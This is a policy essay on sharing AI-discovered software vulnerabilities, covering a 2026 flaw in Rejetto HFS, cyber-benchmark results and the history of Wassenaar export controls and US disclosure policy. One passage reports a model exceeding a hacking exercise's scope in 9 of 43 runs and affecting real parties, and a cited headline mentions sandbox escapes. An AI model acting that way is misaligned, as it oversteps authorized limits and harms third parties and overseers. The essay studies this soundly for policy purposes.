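# Who Should Get Access to AI-Discovered Software Vulnerabilities, and What Past Controls on Intrusion Tools Teach

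## What can be shared, and who has a claim to it

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make the software do something its owner does not allow. Large programs nearly always contain some, and finding them used to take skilled people days or weeks. In 2026 AI models began to find serious ones faster than people could check and repair them. A description of an unrepaired flaw helps both defenders and attackers, so someone has to decide who receives it and when. The same decision arises for the repairs and for the models that find the flaws. Governments and companies handled similar decisions long before AI through export controls, closed government reviews and industry sharing groups, and they added several new arrangements in 2026.

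### One flaw, from discovery to attack

Rejetto HTTP File Server (HFS) is a free program for sharing files from one's own computer over the web. In 2026, researchers at the security company Horizon3 found a critical vulnerability in it that let a stranger take over the server. They used Mythos, a restricted model from the AI developer Anthropic. Horizon3 had access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for trusted partners, which are organizations a developer picks to use a restricted model before others can. When the researchers found the flaw, it was a zero-day, a vulnerability for which the software's maker has had no time to issue a fix, often because the maker does not know of it.

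The patch, a code change that users install as an update, came out in July, as did the flaw's CVE, its public identifier in an international list of disclosed vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-61500* (2026), the entry in a Spanish government database, lists a publication date of July 13 and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. In late September an independent researcher released an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to break into or damage a system. Horizon3 published its own account on September 30. The next day VulnCheck, a company that watches for attacks, detected the first attempts to exploit the flaw.

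In The Hacker News' *Attackers Target Rejetto HFS Flaw That Enables Admin Session Forgery and RCE* (2026), a VulnCheck vice president described those attempts as "small-scale reconnaissance only", with a single Chinese network address probing decoy machines. The company also reported, however, that an actor in China was targeting real vulnerable servers in the United States. On November 30 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used and gave federal agencies a deadline of December 3, according to KBY Technologies' *Rejetto HFS CVE-2026-61500 on CISA KEV*. It is the first publicly known Glasswing finding to reach that list, according to a notice on Horizon3's *Proactive Security Virtual Summit* page.

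In coordinated disclosure, the finder generally tells the software's maker first and publishes details after a fix or a set deadline. The embargo is the period in which those told of the flaw agree to keep it secret. In an update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic put the customary limit at 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users can update before attackers exploit the flaw. Some finders reserve the right to publish early. For example, Horizon3's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets the company publish at once if the maker stops answering or acts in bad faith.

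Horizon3 published its detailed account of the HFS vulnerability at least two months after the patch, longer than the customary wait, and VulnCheck still found vulnerable servers online. The September publications may not have caused the exploitation attempts that followed, because the July CVE entry had already described the weakness and anyone could have studied the patch.

### The model, the findings and the fixes

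Mythos, the report on HFS and the July patch can each be shared without the others, and the risks of sharing them differ a good deal.

Anyone who can prompt the model can use it to search any code they have. Each new target may yield zero-days that nobody else knows about, and the user keeps those findings even if access is later withdrawn. The results also depend on the user's own knowledge. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security researchers Bruce Schneier and David Lie expected Mythos to be weakest on software unlike its training data, such as medical-device firmware and industrial control systems. An attacker who knows one of those fields could compensate for that weakness.

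A model can also do harm that its user never asked for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave the later Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations. AISI has since stopped leaving internet access on by default. Those conditions were unusual, but AISI specializes in this work, and a hospital's IT department would presumably find it harder to contain a model. Output-only access is one way around this problem. The recipient gets a defined product, such as a bug report or a patch, and never prompts the model.

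The findings are a narrower hazard. A report on one flaw endangers the users of one program, and mostly until they install a fix. A large collection of reports is more dangerous, since a thief who copied it would have a stock of zero-days, and each additional recipient is another place it could leak from. Findings can also do damage by being wrong. A candidate finding is a flaw that a model has reported but no person has yet confirmed. Someone has to triage it, which means checking whether it is real, new and serious, and ranking it for repair. Anthropic said that its outside contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time. Schneier on Security pointed out that this figure doesn't show the rate of false alarms in the unfiltered output, which determines how much work recipients must do.

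Nearly everyone agrees that all users should have fixes, but releasing a patch also reveals the flaw. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to see what changed, which is why Horizon3's policy counts the release of any patch as public disclosure. A patch protects only the users who install it, and they need to do so before attackers exploit the flaw. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a study of Project Glasswing, Mosk (2026) cautions that records of vendors' fixes do not show whether or when users installed them.

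Fixes are also in the shortest supply. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects, according to its public disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). It knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight. Some of the others were reported recently, and some projects may have fixed theirs without telling Anthropic. Even so, a policy that only limits who can use the model would leave most of the gap between reported and patched vulnerabilities.

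### Who has a claim

At least six groups can make a reasonable case for some kind of access, and they need different things.

- Software vendors such as Microsoft and Apple own their code and can change it. With the model, a vendor can search source code that outsiders never see, repair it and send the update to every customer. Schneier and Lie, who are critical of much else about the restricted release, thought it sensible to start with the largest vendors for this reason.
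- Open-source maintainers are the people or small groups responsible for projects whose code anyone may read and reuse, often without pay. A maintainer has a vendor's power to repair and a fraction of its time. More findings may simply mean a longer queue, so a tested patch, or a person to do the triage, could be worth more than the model.
- Operators, hospitals and utilities among them, run software that others wrote and mostly cannot change it. They need the patch, and until there is one, a warning clear enough to let them disconnect or watch the affected machines. Some also depend on bespoke systems that no large vendor will search for them.
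- Independent researchers look for flaws in other people's software and report them for credit or for a bug bounty, a payment for each valid report. Mosk counts about 7,200 outside people and teams with credit for at least one vulnerability in 2024, and writes that external researchers had to make do with public models while Glasswing firms used Mythos. With access they could search code that its owners neglect. Schneier and Lie wanted structured access for academics and for specialists in fields such as medical devices. One reader replied under their essay that they had not mentioned the risks of wider distribution, and asked what happens when professors share the model with their graduate students.
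- Governments can use the model and its findings to defend their own networks and to warn operators. Their intelligence services may also want to keep a flaw secret and exploit it. Some governments settle that conflict through an equities process, a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a vulnerability or hold on to it.
- Defenders abroad run much of the same software. Anthropic's terms bar companies controlled from China and Russia from all its models, so Huawei, Lenovo and Kaspersky could not search their own products with Mythos. Customers in other countries use those products too. A finding or a patch can cross a border that the model may not.

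These claims only partly conflict. Giving an operator a patch does not stop a vendor from getting the model. The serious competition is for early use of the model and for the time of the people who confirm findings and write fixes.

### How far ahead the restricted models are

Early access matters only if the restricted model can do something that public models cannot. Anthropic announced the first version, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026, and said it would not make the model generally available. The first outside measurements suggested a real jump in capability.

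AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems but did not extend that conclusion to well-defended ones.

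Mythos Preview's lead over public models depended on the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on the same kinds of task in AISI's tests, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* both reported. Tests of exploit-building gave different results. *ExploitGym* gives a model 898 cases from real software, each with an input that triggers a known flaw, and the model must produce a working exploit. ExploitBench scores how far a model gets toward running its own commands through flaws in V8, the engine inside Chrome and other programs. AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used ExploitBench in its own evaluation.

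| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI expert-level exercises, later comparison | 68.6% | 71.4% | Digital Watch |
| AISI corporate network attack, completed runs | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | AISI; Digital Watch |
| ExploitGym, working exploits out of 898 | 157 | 120 | *ExploitGym* |
| ExploitBench, CAISI evaluation | 57.2 | 40.7 | Mosk |
| ExploitBench, original results, average out of 16 | 9.90 | 5.51 | The Decoder |
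| ExploitBench, original results, flaws taken to the top tier, out of 41 | 21 | 2 | The Decoder |

The research group Epoch AI offers two explanations for the disagreement. Some early testers had an older version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI measured in April, and scores on several of the benchmarks were already close to the maximum, so a better model could not score much higher. Epoch AI's own index shows Mythos Preview as a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. The table seems to support this too, since Mythos Preview has little or no lead on the exercises but a clear lead in turning a known flaw into a full attack. The case for a lead in finding flaws is weaker. Schneier and Lie note that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models.

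Whatever the lead was in April, it did not last. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview was completing AISI's corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 an industrial-control simulation that no model had finished before, as Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported. Then the public models caught up with the original. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* reproduces an ExploitBench comparison from OpenAI in which GPT-5.6 Sol, a broadly available model, scores 73.5%, Mythos Preview 74.2% and Mythos 5 78%. (These figures are not on the same footing as CAISI's 57.2, so only the order within OpenAI's comparison means much.)

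*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest tier. The challenges used current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, which makes them closer to real attacks than most benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra also found new zero-days in a widely deployed database system, a common browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular is disclosing them to the parties concerned, and it left out the specifics because some may still be present in systems that people use. In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which it describes as even better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

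A restricted release gives its recipients a head start of some months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task a model can complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. AISI also found that models anyone can download trail by less than the 6 to 10 months they did in 2025. The term "Mythos-class", meaning roughly as able as Mythos Preview to find and exploit vulnerabilities, applied to one restricted model in April and to several models by the end of the year.

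### What any arrangement has to settle

With a head start that short, it matters a good deal who gets access first. In April Anthropic made that decision alone. Schneier and Lie objected that a private company was choosing which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend now and which to leave waiting, while the people who depend on a hospital or a power grid had no say. A government or an industry body could choose instead, or a published rule could set the order.

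Outsiders who see only selected successes cannot judge a developer's choice of partners or its claims about what those partners found. Schneier and Lie asked for independent auditing, mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. Each measure would mean giving up some secrecy, and an auditor who sees unpatched vulnerabilities is one more person who could leak them.

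The last question is how to reach people with few resources, such as a maintainer who works on a project in the evenings or a small utility with no security staff. Neither is likely to apply for a partner program, and neither could do much with a frontier model if given one. The HFS patch had been free and public for about four months when CISA set federal agencies a deadline for installing it, and most owners of HFS servers have no agency to set them a deadline.

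## The 2013 Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

In December 2013 the 41 member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to require export licenses for certain hacking tools. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. But the wording also seemed to cover tools and information that security researchers exchange every day. The United States did not put a revised version into force until March 2022. Meanwhile, officials, companies and researchers argued over how to keep intrusion tools from some people without hindering those who repair software. People deciding who should get access to AI-discovered vulnerabilities now face much the same difficulty.

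### One list, many laws

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, is a voluntary group of states that agree on two export-control lists, one for weapons and one for dual-use goods, which are civilian products that can also serve a military purpose. Members change the lists by consensus at a yearly meeting, and each then writes the changes into its own law. A company that wants to sell a listed item abroad must get a license from its own government. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) points out that members cannot veto one another's sales, unlike members of the Cold War body that preceded the Arrangement.

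By 2025 the Arrangement had 42 members, among them the United States, Russia, Ukraine and every EU country except Cyprus. China and Israel are not members, though Israel applies the dual-use list through its own law, according to *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study by Bromley and Maletta (2025) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

The 2013 additions came out of the Arab Spring. After the 2011 uprisings, reporters and campaigners found that governments accused of torturing their opponents had Western surveillance products. *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) names Gamma International, Amesys and Hacking Team among the suppliers. Human-rights groups sued a French company over equipment it had provided to the Libyan government, and Privacy International pressed the British government to use its existing powers over exports of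 intrusion software. Britain and France then negotiated two additions to the dual-use list (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). One covers systems that collect and search traffic on the scale of a national internet network. The other, on intrusion software, drew nearly all the controversy.

### What the 2013 text covers

Software must meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. First, it must be "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's "protective countermeasures". Second, it must either extract or alter data, or change "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that the device runs instructions from outside. Many exploits fit that last description. A note to the definition exempts a few kinds of program, including debuggers and reverse-engineering tools.

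The members then listed the systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. They also listed the "technology" for developing intrusion software, which in export law mostly means technical information, and the software and know-how used to make the listed tools. In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) believed the members chose this two-step design because a direct control on malicious code would have stopped researchers from sending each other samples. They shared that concern but thought the design failed to address it.

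Four ordinary cases show how the controls work in practice. The simplest is commercial spyware. A police force that buys a package such as Gamma's FinFisher gets a program that hides on a suspect's phone and a console for infecting phones, sending commands and reading the data that comes back. The hidden program is intrusion software, which doesn't need an export license on its own. The seller does need a license for the console, because it operates and communicates with intrusion software. Since the hidden program is of little use to the police without the console, the control effectively covers the whole product.

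A penetration-testing tool does many of the same things as the spyware console. Companies pay testers to attack their networks and find weak points, and the testers use products that send exploits to a machine and then control it remotely. The difference is that the network's owner has given permission. Neither the definition nor the 2013 list entries mention permission, so on a plain reading the tool needs a license.

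Suppose instead that a researcher in Ohio finds a flaw in a German company's product and emails the company an exploit to prove it. She may send the exploit because the two-step design doesn't control intrusion software itself. But the company also needs to know how the flaw works and how to trigger it reliably. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so she might have to wait for a license before sending it. If she includes a script that produces variants of the exploit, the script could count as software for generating intrusion software.

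An automatic updater is harder to classify. It replaces code on a device from outside and changes what a program does next, and some security updates also have to get around the device's own protections. Most updaters probably fall outside the 2013 text, because the code they install is not meant to evade anything. But as an article on the law site Just Security pointed out, it is unclear when a line of code becomes "specially designed" for installing intrusion software, as opposed to installing any software package. FinFisher exploited weaknesses in software update procedures to get onto people's machines, so an updater and a spyware installer can look alike from the outside.

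### What the drafters meant and what critics read

People involved in the negotiations told writers at Just Security that they wanted to curb trade in the large systems that spread and run intrusion software, not in exploits or the rootkits (programs that conceal an intruder's presence) that researchers use legitimately. A surveillance system takes a lot of labor and supporting software to build, while an exploit may not. The drafters hoped the words "generation, operation or delivery" would capture that difference. The writers accepted that this was the intent but doubted that the wording achieved it, because it was unclear where a security auditor's rootkit ended and her tool for installing it began.

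Some human-rights advocates thought the text was already narrow enough. In 2015 the independent researcher Collin Anderson wrote a white paper for the digital-rights group Access and introduced it in *New white paper recommends targeted approach to controlling export*. He compared the two new controls with technical documentation for products then on the market and found both controls narrowly tailored, according to Access Now's summary. The argument for such controls is that a government learns from a license application who is buying a spyware system and for what purpose, and can refuse the sale. Without a license requirement, officials may learn of a sale only when a laboratory examines a victim's phone.

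The best-known technical objection came from the computer scientists Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014), who published it in the magazine *;login:* that August and then, with D J Capelis, in a longer version in October. They argued that the text confused a technique with one of its uses. Antivirus products, remote-management software and operating systems all change a program's standard execution path. Developers use Microsoft's Detours library, which is made for this purpose, to patch and debug running software. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself in the same way and protected people when Microsoft offered nothing comparable. Automation worried the researchers more. They considered automatic exploit generation, in which a program finds a flaw and builds an exploit for it, the most promising way to work out which flaws to fix first, but the word "generation"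 in the text clearly brought it under the controls. They argued that letting researchers exchange finished exploits helped little, because effective communication meant exchanging "recipes, tools, and frameworks".

Bratus and colleagues overstate part of their case. They call the clause on execution paths the centerpiece of the definition, but software must also be specially designed to evade monitoring or defeat protection, and Microsoft could reasonably say that Detours is not. Even so, a small company would have to make that argument to a licensing officer, probably with a lawyer's help, before it shipped anything. Their point about automatic exploit generation holds up better, because a tool that builds exploits to rank vulnerabilities for repair builds the same exploits an attacker would want.

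Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, roughly software that sends out data it did not create and does so without the informed permission of the data's creator or the device's user or administrator. Surveillance is hardly possible without sending data out, and the definition depends on permission, which the Wassenaar text had left out. It would have covered FinFisher and exempted most penetration testing. It would not have covered tools that damage a system without taking data from it. That gap mattered less in 2014, when the stated purpose was to protect activists from surveillance, than it would for a rule about vulnerabilities in general.

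### The American proposal of 2015

The EU had added the new controls to its own list by 2015. The United States took much longer, and its first attempt went badly. On May 20, 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, published a draft for comment, titled *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015).

The draft kept the Arrangement's wording but added strict American conditions. Exporters would need a license for every country except Canada. Almost none of the usual license exceptions would apply, apart from some for exports to or on behalf of the US government. Many security products contain encryption and had been exported under an exception for encryption goods, which they would lose. The bureau would review some applications favorably, such as those for US companies' subsidiaries in most countries or for the governments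 of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It would apply a presumption of denial to any item that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". Applicants would have to describe the product's technical capabilities in a letter and provide the relevant source code on request.

The bureau also wrote that the controlled tools included penetration-testing products that use intrusion software to identify vulnerabilities, and that the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". American officials thus confirmed two readings of the list entries that critics had feared and that the drafters had disowned, at least for research. The bureau expected to soften the rule's effect by issuing broad licenses. It admitted that it did not know what that effect would be, and asked companies whether the rule would harm their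 legitimate vulnerability research.

The agency received almost 300 comments. In the Federal Register (2021), it sorted the objections into three groups: the entries covered more than anyone intended, licensing heavily burdened useful transactions, and the control on technology for developing intrusion software could "cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* describes one hypothetical case that commenters raised, which was the Ohio researcher's problem. Someone discovers a vulnerability in a foreign company's platform but cannot warn the company until a license arrives, which leaves users exposed in the meantime.

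Industry opposed the American version, and so did human-rights and internet-freedom organizations, whose cause had produced the controls. The security companies Symantec and FireEye said the definition covered legitimate products, including many endpoint-security programs, that hook into a system and modify its code. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, complained that the official FAQ had made the scope less clear. Hinck also reports a worry that companies might need a license even to share an exploit with a foreign national, which would be awkward for a security team with members from several countries.

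### Renegotiation

The Commerce Department dropped the proposal within the year. Commenters had objected to the Wassenaar text as well as the proposed rule, so the government decided to go back to the other Wassenaar members instead of writing a less strict rule around the same text. In March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the United States would try to have the intrusion-software controls removed altogether.

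At the December 2016 meeting, the American delegation, which by then included technical experts from the security community, could not persuade the other 40 members to accept narrower language, according to Hinck. Korzak dates changes in the wording to both 2016 and 2017, so the members may have agreed on something smaller in 2016. Lawmakers from both parties urged the incoming Trump administration to keep seeking narrower language, and in December 2017 the members agreed to three substantive changes.

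- The entries on tools now refer to the "command and control" of intrusion software, where they had referred to operating and communicating with it. The newer phrase fits a spyware console and is harder to stretch over an ordinary program that happens to exchange data with another.
- Technology is exempt when people exchange it for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Disclosure here means identifying, reporting or analyzing a vulnerability with those responsible for fixing it or for coordinating the fix. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people in the corresponding role.
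- Products that do no more than provide basic software updates and upgrades are exempt.

Another note preserved each government's right to check that exporters qualify. The members did not change the definition of intrusion software or exempt penetration-testing tools. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the American delegation, welcomed the changes as fixes for the industry's complaints. Hinck was more cautious because the changes did not seem to help legitimate tools used for purposes other than disclosure or incident response.

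Moussouris remained unenthusiastic about export controls. In Axios' *When governments turn spyware on citizens* (2018), she said two decades of experience had shown controls on software to be "hard to do with surgical precision". She suggested sanctions against governments that misuse spyware, or action under the US military's new cyber strategy. Both respond to conduct that has already happened, so they avoid the problem of defining a tool in advance but come too late for the first victims.

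### The 2021 rule and its license exception

The Commerce Department published its second attempt on October 21, 2021. The rule took effect on March 7, 2022, and the department finished revising it that May. Officials still described its purpose in human-rights terms. A law firm's alert, *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021), quotes the department's wish to "help ensure that U.S. companies are not fueling authoritarian practices". The rule adopts the 2017 wording and adds a license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE).

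Any exporter subject to the American rules can use ACE to send the listed intrusion and network-surveillance items to most of the world without applying for permission. The limits depend mainly on who the recipient is. The regulation sorts countries into lettered groups, with embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea in the E groups and countries that raise various security concerns in the D groups. China and Russia are in D:1. The table follows the text in force in August 2026, which eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* reproduces.

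| Recipient | Can the exporter use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country (E:1 or E:2) | No |
| A government body of a country in any D group | No, except that police, courts and national incident-response teams in a few partner countries may receive certain items after an attack, and the response teams also for disclosure |
| A private company or person in a D:1 or D:5 country | Yes for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. For other purposes, only intrusion-related items, and only to US subsidiaries, banks and other financial firms, insurers and civilian medical institutions |
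| Anyone elsewhere, including a government | Yes |

In every row, the exception is also unavailable to anyone who knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the item to interfere with a computer system without its owner's authorization. A spyware seller would struggle to meet that condition even when the customer is a friendly police force, because the product is designed to read people's phones secretly. A penetration tester with a signed contract meets it easily. The owner's permission was missing from the 2013 text, but by 2021 it had become a central test in American law.

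The other cases from 2013 are also easier to resolve now. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) tells researchers that they need no authorization to disclose an exploit privately to a foreign vendor. The exploit was never on the control list, and the explanation sent with it is exempt when its purpose is to get the vulnerability fixed. This exemption for information applies even when the recipient is a government body in a D-group country, although sending the same body a controlled tool would require a license. Ordinary updaters have their own exemption. Penetration-testing tools remain complicated because many still fall under the older encryption rules, which have separate exceptions. A tester who travels with the software on a laptop can usually rely on another exception for tools of the trade.

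Only 12 people or organizations commented on the 2021 rule. One company objected that requiring firms to check whether foreign bug-bounty hunters worked for a government before talking to them would discourage cross-border cooperation. The department conceded in the Federal Register (2022) that some exporters would have to make such checks, but it kept the requirement because a government on the list could otherwise acquire the tools through a contractor. It also added detail on who counts as a government. The definition includes a power company or an airport if the state owns a quarter of its voting shares, but not a public hospital, because medical institutions are on the favored list.

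The department expected the burden to be small. It estimated the yearly cost of compliance at $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, but nobody submitted alternative figures. Export data for 2020 showed 980 shipments in the existing categories affected by the rule, and the department expected 120 of them to require a license.

### Effects on spyware sales and on research

The EU has the longest run of data because its member states report their licensing decisions. According to figures compiled by Bromley and Maletta, EU governments approved between 7 and 25 licenses a year from 2015 to 2021 for systems that generate, control or deliver intrusion software, and exporters applied for 20 in 2022. The 2017 figures include refusals by product type. Governments refused 13 applications for intrusion-software systems that year and approved 16, compared with 20 refused and 168 approved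 for phone-interception equipment. Officials therefore seem to have scrutinized intrusion tools closely, at least that year, and some sales by European companies presumably fell through.

It is hard to conclude much more from the figures, because they do not show which products the licenses covered and only 14 member states supplied data for 2022. Bromley and Maletta see signs that some governments apply the entry to advanced penetration-testing tools and exploits as well as to spyware. A refused customer may also have bought from another seller. Bromley and Maletta count 43 companies in 18 countries that make spyware, more than half of them in India, Israel and Italy. Nobody made a comparable count in 2013, so this one cannot show whether the controls slowed the industry's growth.

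Some of the best-known abuses happened with government approval or where no approval was needed. The Greek government admitted giving the spyware company Intellexa a license to export its Predator product to Madagascar, according to a press report that Bromley and Maletta cite. Sales of this class of product between EU countries need no license. In 2023 a committee of the European Parliament found that several EU governments had used the Israeli company NSO Group's Pegasus spyware in violation of EU law. The strictness of a licensing system depends on the officials who run it, and in these cases governments were also customers.

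The United States has put more of its effort into blacklisting individual companies. It placed the Israeli firms NSO Group and Candiru on a trade blacklist in November 2021 and added Intellexa companies in July 2023. Blacklisting a company is faster than adding a product to the Wassenaar control list because it requires neither consensus among 42 states nor a technical definition of the product. But it follows misconduct, so it does little about suppliers that have not yet been caught.

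Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the controls have achieved. Bromley and Maletta write that export controls and sanctions together have had significant results, and they want governments to extend and harmonize them. Their evidence mostly shows activity, in the form of definitions that many states now share and records of sales, refusals and blacklistings. They do not claim to have found a fall in the misuse of spyware, which would be better evidence. Korzak is more skeptical. In her view, the controls cover only a small subset of spyware products, leave out important producing countries and depend on how strictly each member applies them, and companies can avoid a license requirement by moving their offices. She also holds that the American dispute delayed international progress for several years and that the argument over cybersecurity pushed human-rights concerns aside. She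 still regards the 2013 additions as the most concrete attempt so far to regulate commercial spyware. States continue to rely on export controls. SIPRI's *Good Practice Guide* (2026) notes that countries backing the Pall Mall Process, a Franco-British initiative on commercial hacking tools, have committed to using them.

The evidence on how the controls affected research is weaker still. The 300 American comments were predictions about a rule that never took effect, and Korzak reports researchers' fears but doesn't measure whether they came true. The European record is a partial check, since the original 2013 wording was in force there for nearly three years before the members amended it. EU governments approved 7 licenses under the entry in 2015 and 25 in 2016. If ordinary exchanges among researchers had needed licenses, and researchers had applied for them, the totals would surely have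 been much higher. Perhaps officials read the text narrowly, as Anderson had, or perhaps researchers didn't know about the rule, ignored it or kept their findings to themselves. Licensing data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Lessons for sharing tools and findings

Much of the trouble came from defining dangerous tools by their technique. Defenders and attackers use the same techniques, so a broad definition restricts both, while suppliers can easily design products to avoid a narrow one. Digital forensics tools, which were added to the Wassenaar list in 2019, illustrate the second problem. At least 15 EU companies appear to supply them, yet Bromley and Maletta found only two reported license applications over 2021 and 2022, possibly because many products fall short of the technical thresholds. The American rule became workable once it relied more on who receives an item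 and what the exporter knows about its use. A rule for AI-discovered vulnerabilities would probably have to do the same. Somebody would then have to vet recipients, and volunteer researchers often lack the resources that large companies have for this.

The drafters had said publicly that they did not mean to control exploits or research, but this did not protect researchers. The Commerce Department still drafted a presumption of denial for zero-day capabilities. Officials decide applications based on the text, so the negotiators' intentions count only if they are written into it.

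The 2017 exemptions cover people who repair software and those who coordinate repairs, and the Bureau of Industry and Security lists bug-bounty organizations and national response teams as examples of coordinators. They do not cover researchers who share unpublished exploit-development details to learn from each other, with no particular repair in view. Commenters on the 2021 rule asked for an exemption for such sharing. The Commerce Department declined in its 2022 reply, saying that most general information about threats and vulnerable products already needs no license. This limit is defensible, but it excludes independent researchers more often than vendors.

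Ruohonen and Kimppa criticize the Wassenaar members for adopting the 2013 amendments without extensive public discussion. The Commerce Department did ask for comments and changed course in response, but by then 41 governments had agreed on the wording and any one of them could block a correction. It took two more rounds of negotiation to add exemptions that a few security researchers could easily have suggested beforehand. A developer or a single government can revise its own access rules far more quickly, which is an argument for trying rules out before putting them into an international agreement.

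Differences in how countries applied the controls would have weakened even a well-drafted text. For several years the EU enforced the controls and the United States did not. Israel, which had the most spyware companies in SIPRI's count, set out in early 2016 to define intrusion software more rigorously, then substantially cut its license requirements a few months later. Something similar had happened after the Arrangement extended its controls to strong encryption in 1998. Within two years, the EU had abolished those controls for trade among its members and the United States had relaxed its rules to match. Such differences are hard for outsiders to see unless governments publish their licensing decisions. Britain and Switzerland publish figures detailed enough to identify surveillance tools. A US law of August 2025 requires a yearly report to Congress, but the public will see only aggregate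 statistics from it.

Governments also differ, or have not decided, on whether it counts as an export when only the results of running software cross a border. American officials have told penetration testers that running their software from a server in the United States for a client abroad is not an export. Some spyware companies appear to sell access to software that stays on their own servers, and Bromley and Maletta urge the EU to find out how its members treat such sales. Customers use most frontier AI models in this way, including the Anthropic models that the Commerce Department placed under export controls in June 2026.

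## How governments decide whether to disclose a flaw

Government agencies find or buy software vulnerabilities, and officials have to decide what to do with each one. They can tell the software's maker, who then fixes the flaw for every user, or they can keep it secret and use it to spy on other states, terrorists and criminals. A government's own citizens usually run the same software as its targets, so it can't fix the flaw for its citizens while leaving its targets exposed.

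Several governments have published the equities process they use to decide whether to disclose a flaw. The American one, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), dates from 2010, but the public knew little about it until the White House released its charter on November 15, 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presents the release as a response to demands for openness. Those demands had grown after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked attack tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency.

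### The American process

The charter applies when any part of the federal government learns of a newly discovered vulnerability that is not publicly known. It excludes some weaknesses, such as badly configured devices and products designed without security features. An ordinary case goes through up to six steps.

1. The agency that learned of the flaw submits it to the secretariat, with a description, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
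2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to claim a stake in the matter and to accept or dispute the recommendation.
3. If an agency disputes it, the two sides and their experts have seven business days to reach agreement.
4. If they fail, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which looks for consensus and otherwise takes a majority vote.
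5. An agency that loses the vote has five business days to appeal to the National Security Council's committees, where more senior officials decide.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the maker within seven business days where it can. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year until the flaw becomes public or someone fixes it.

The board has members from ten bodies: the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the White House budget office, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The NSA, the FBI and the military's Cyber Command take part through their parent departments. Several members have everyday reasons to want secure software, such as Treasury's concern with banks and Energy's with the power grid.

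The NSA, which probably has the most to lose from disclosure, serves as secretariat. It circulates the submissions, keeps the records and prepares an annual report. The role gives it no extra vote, and the agency also has a defensive mission, to protect military and classified networks.

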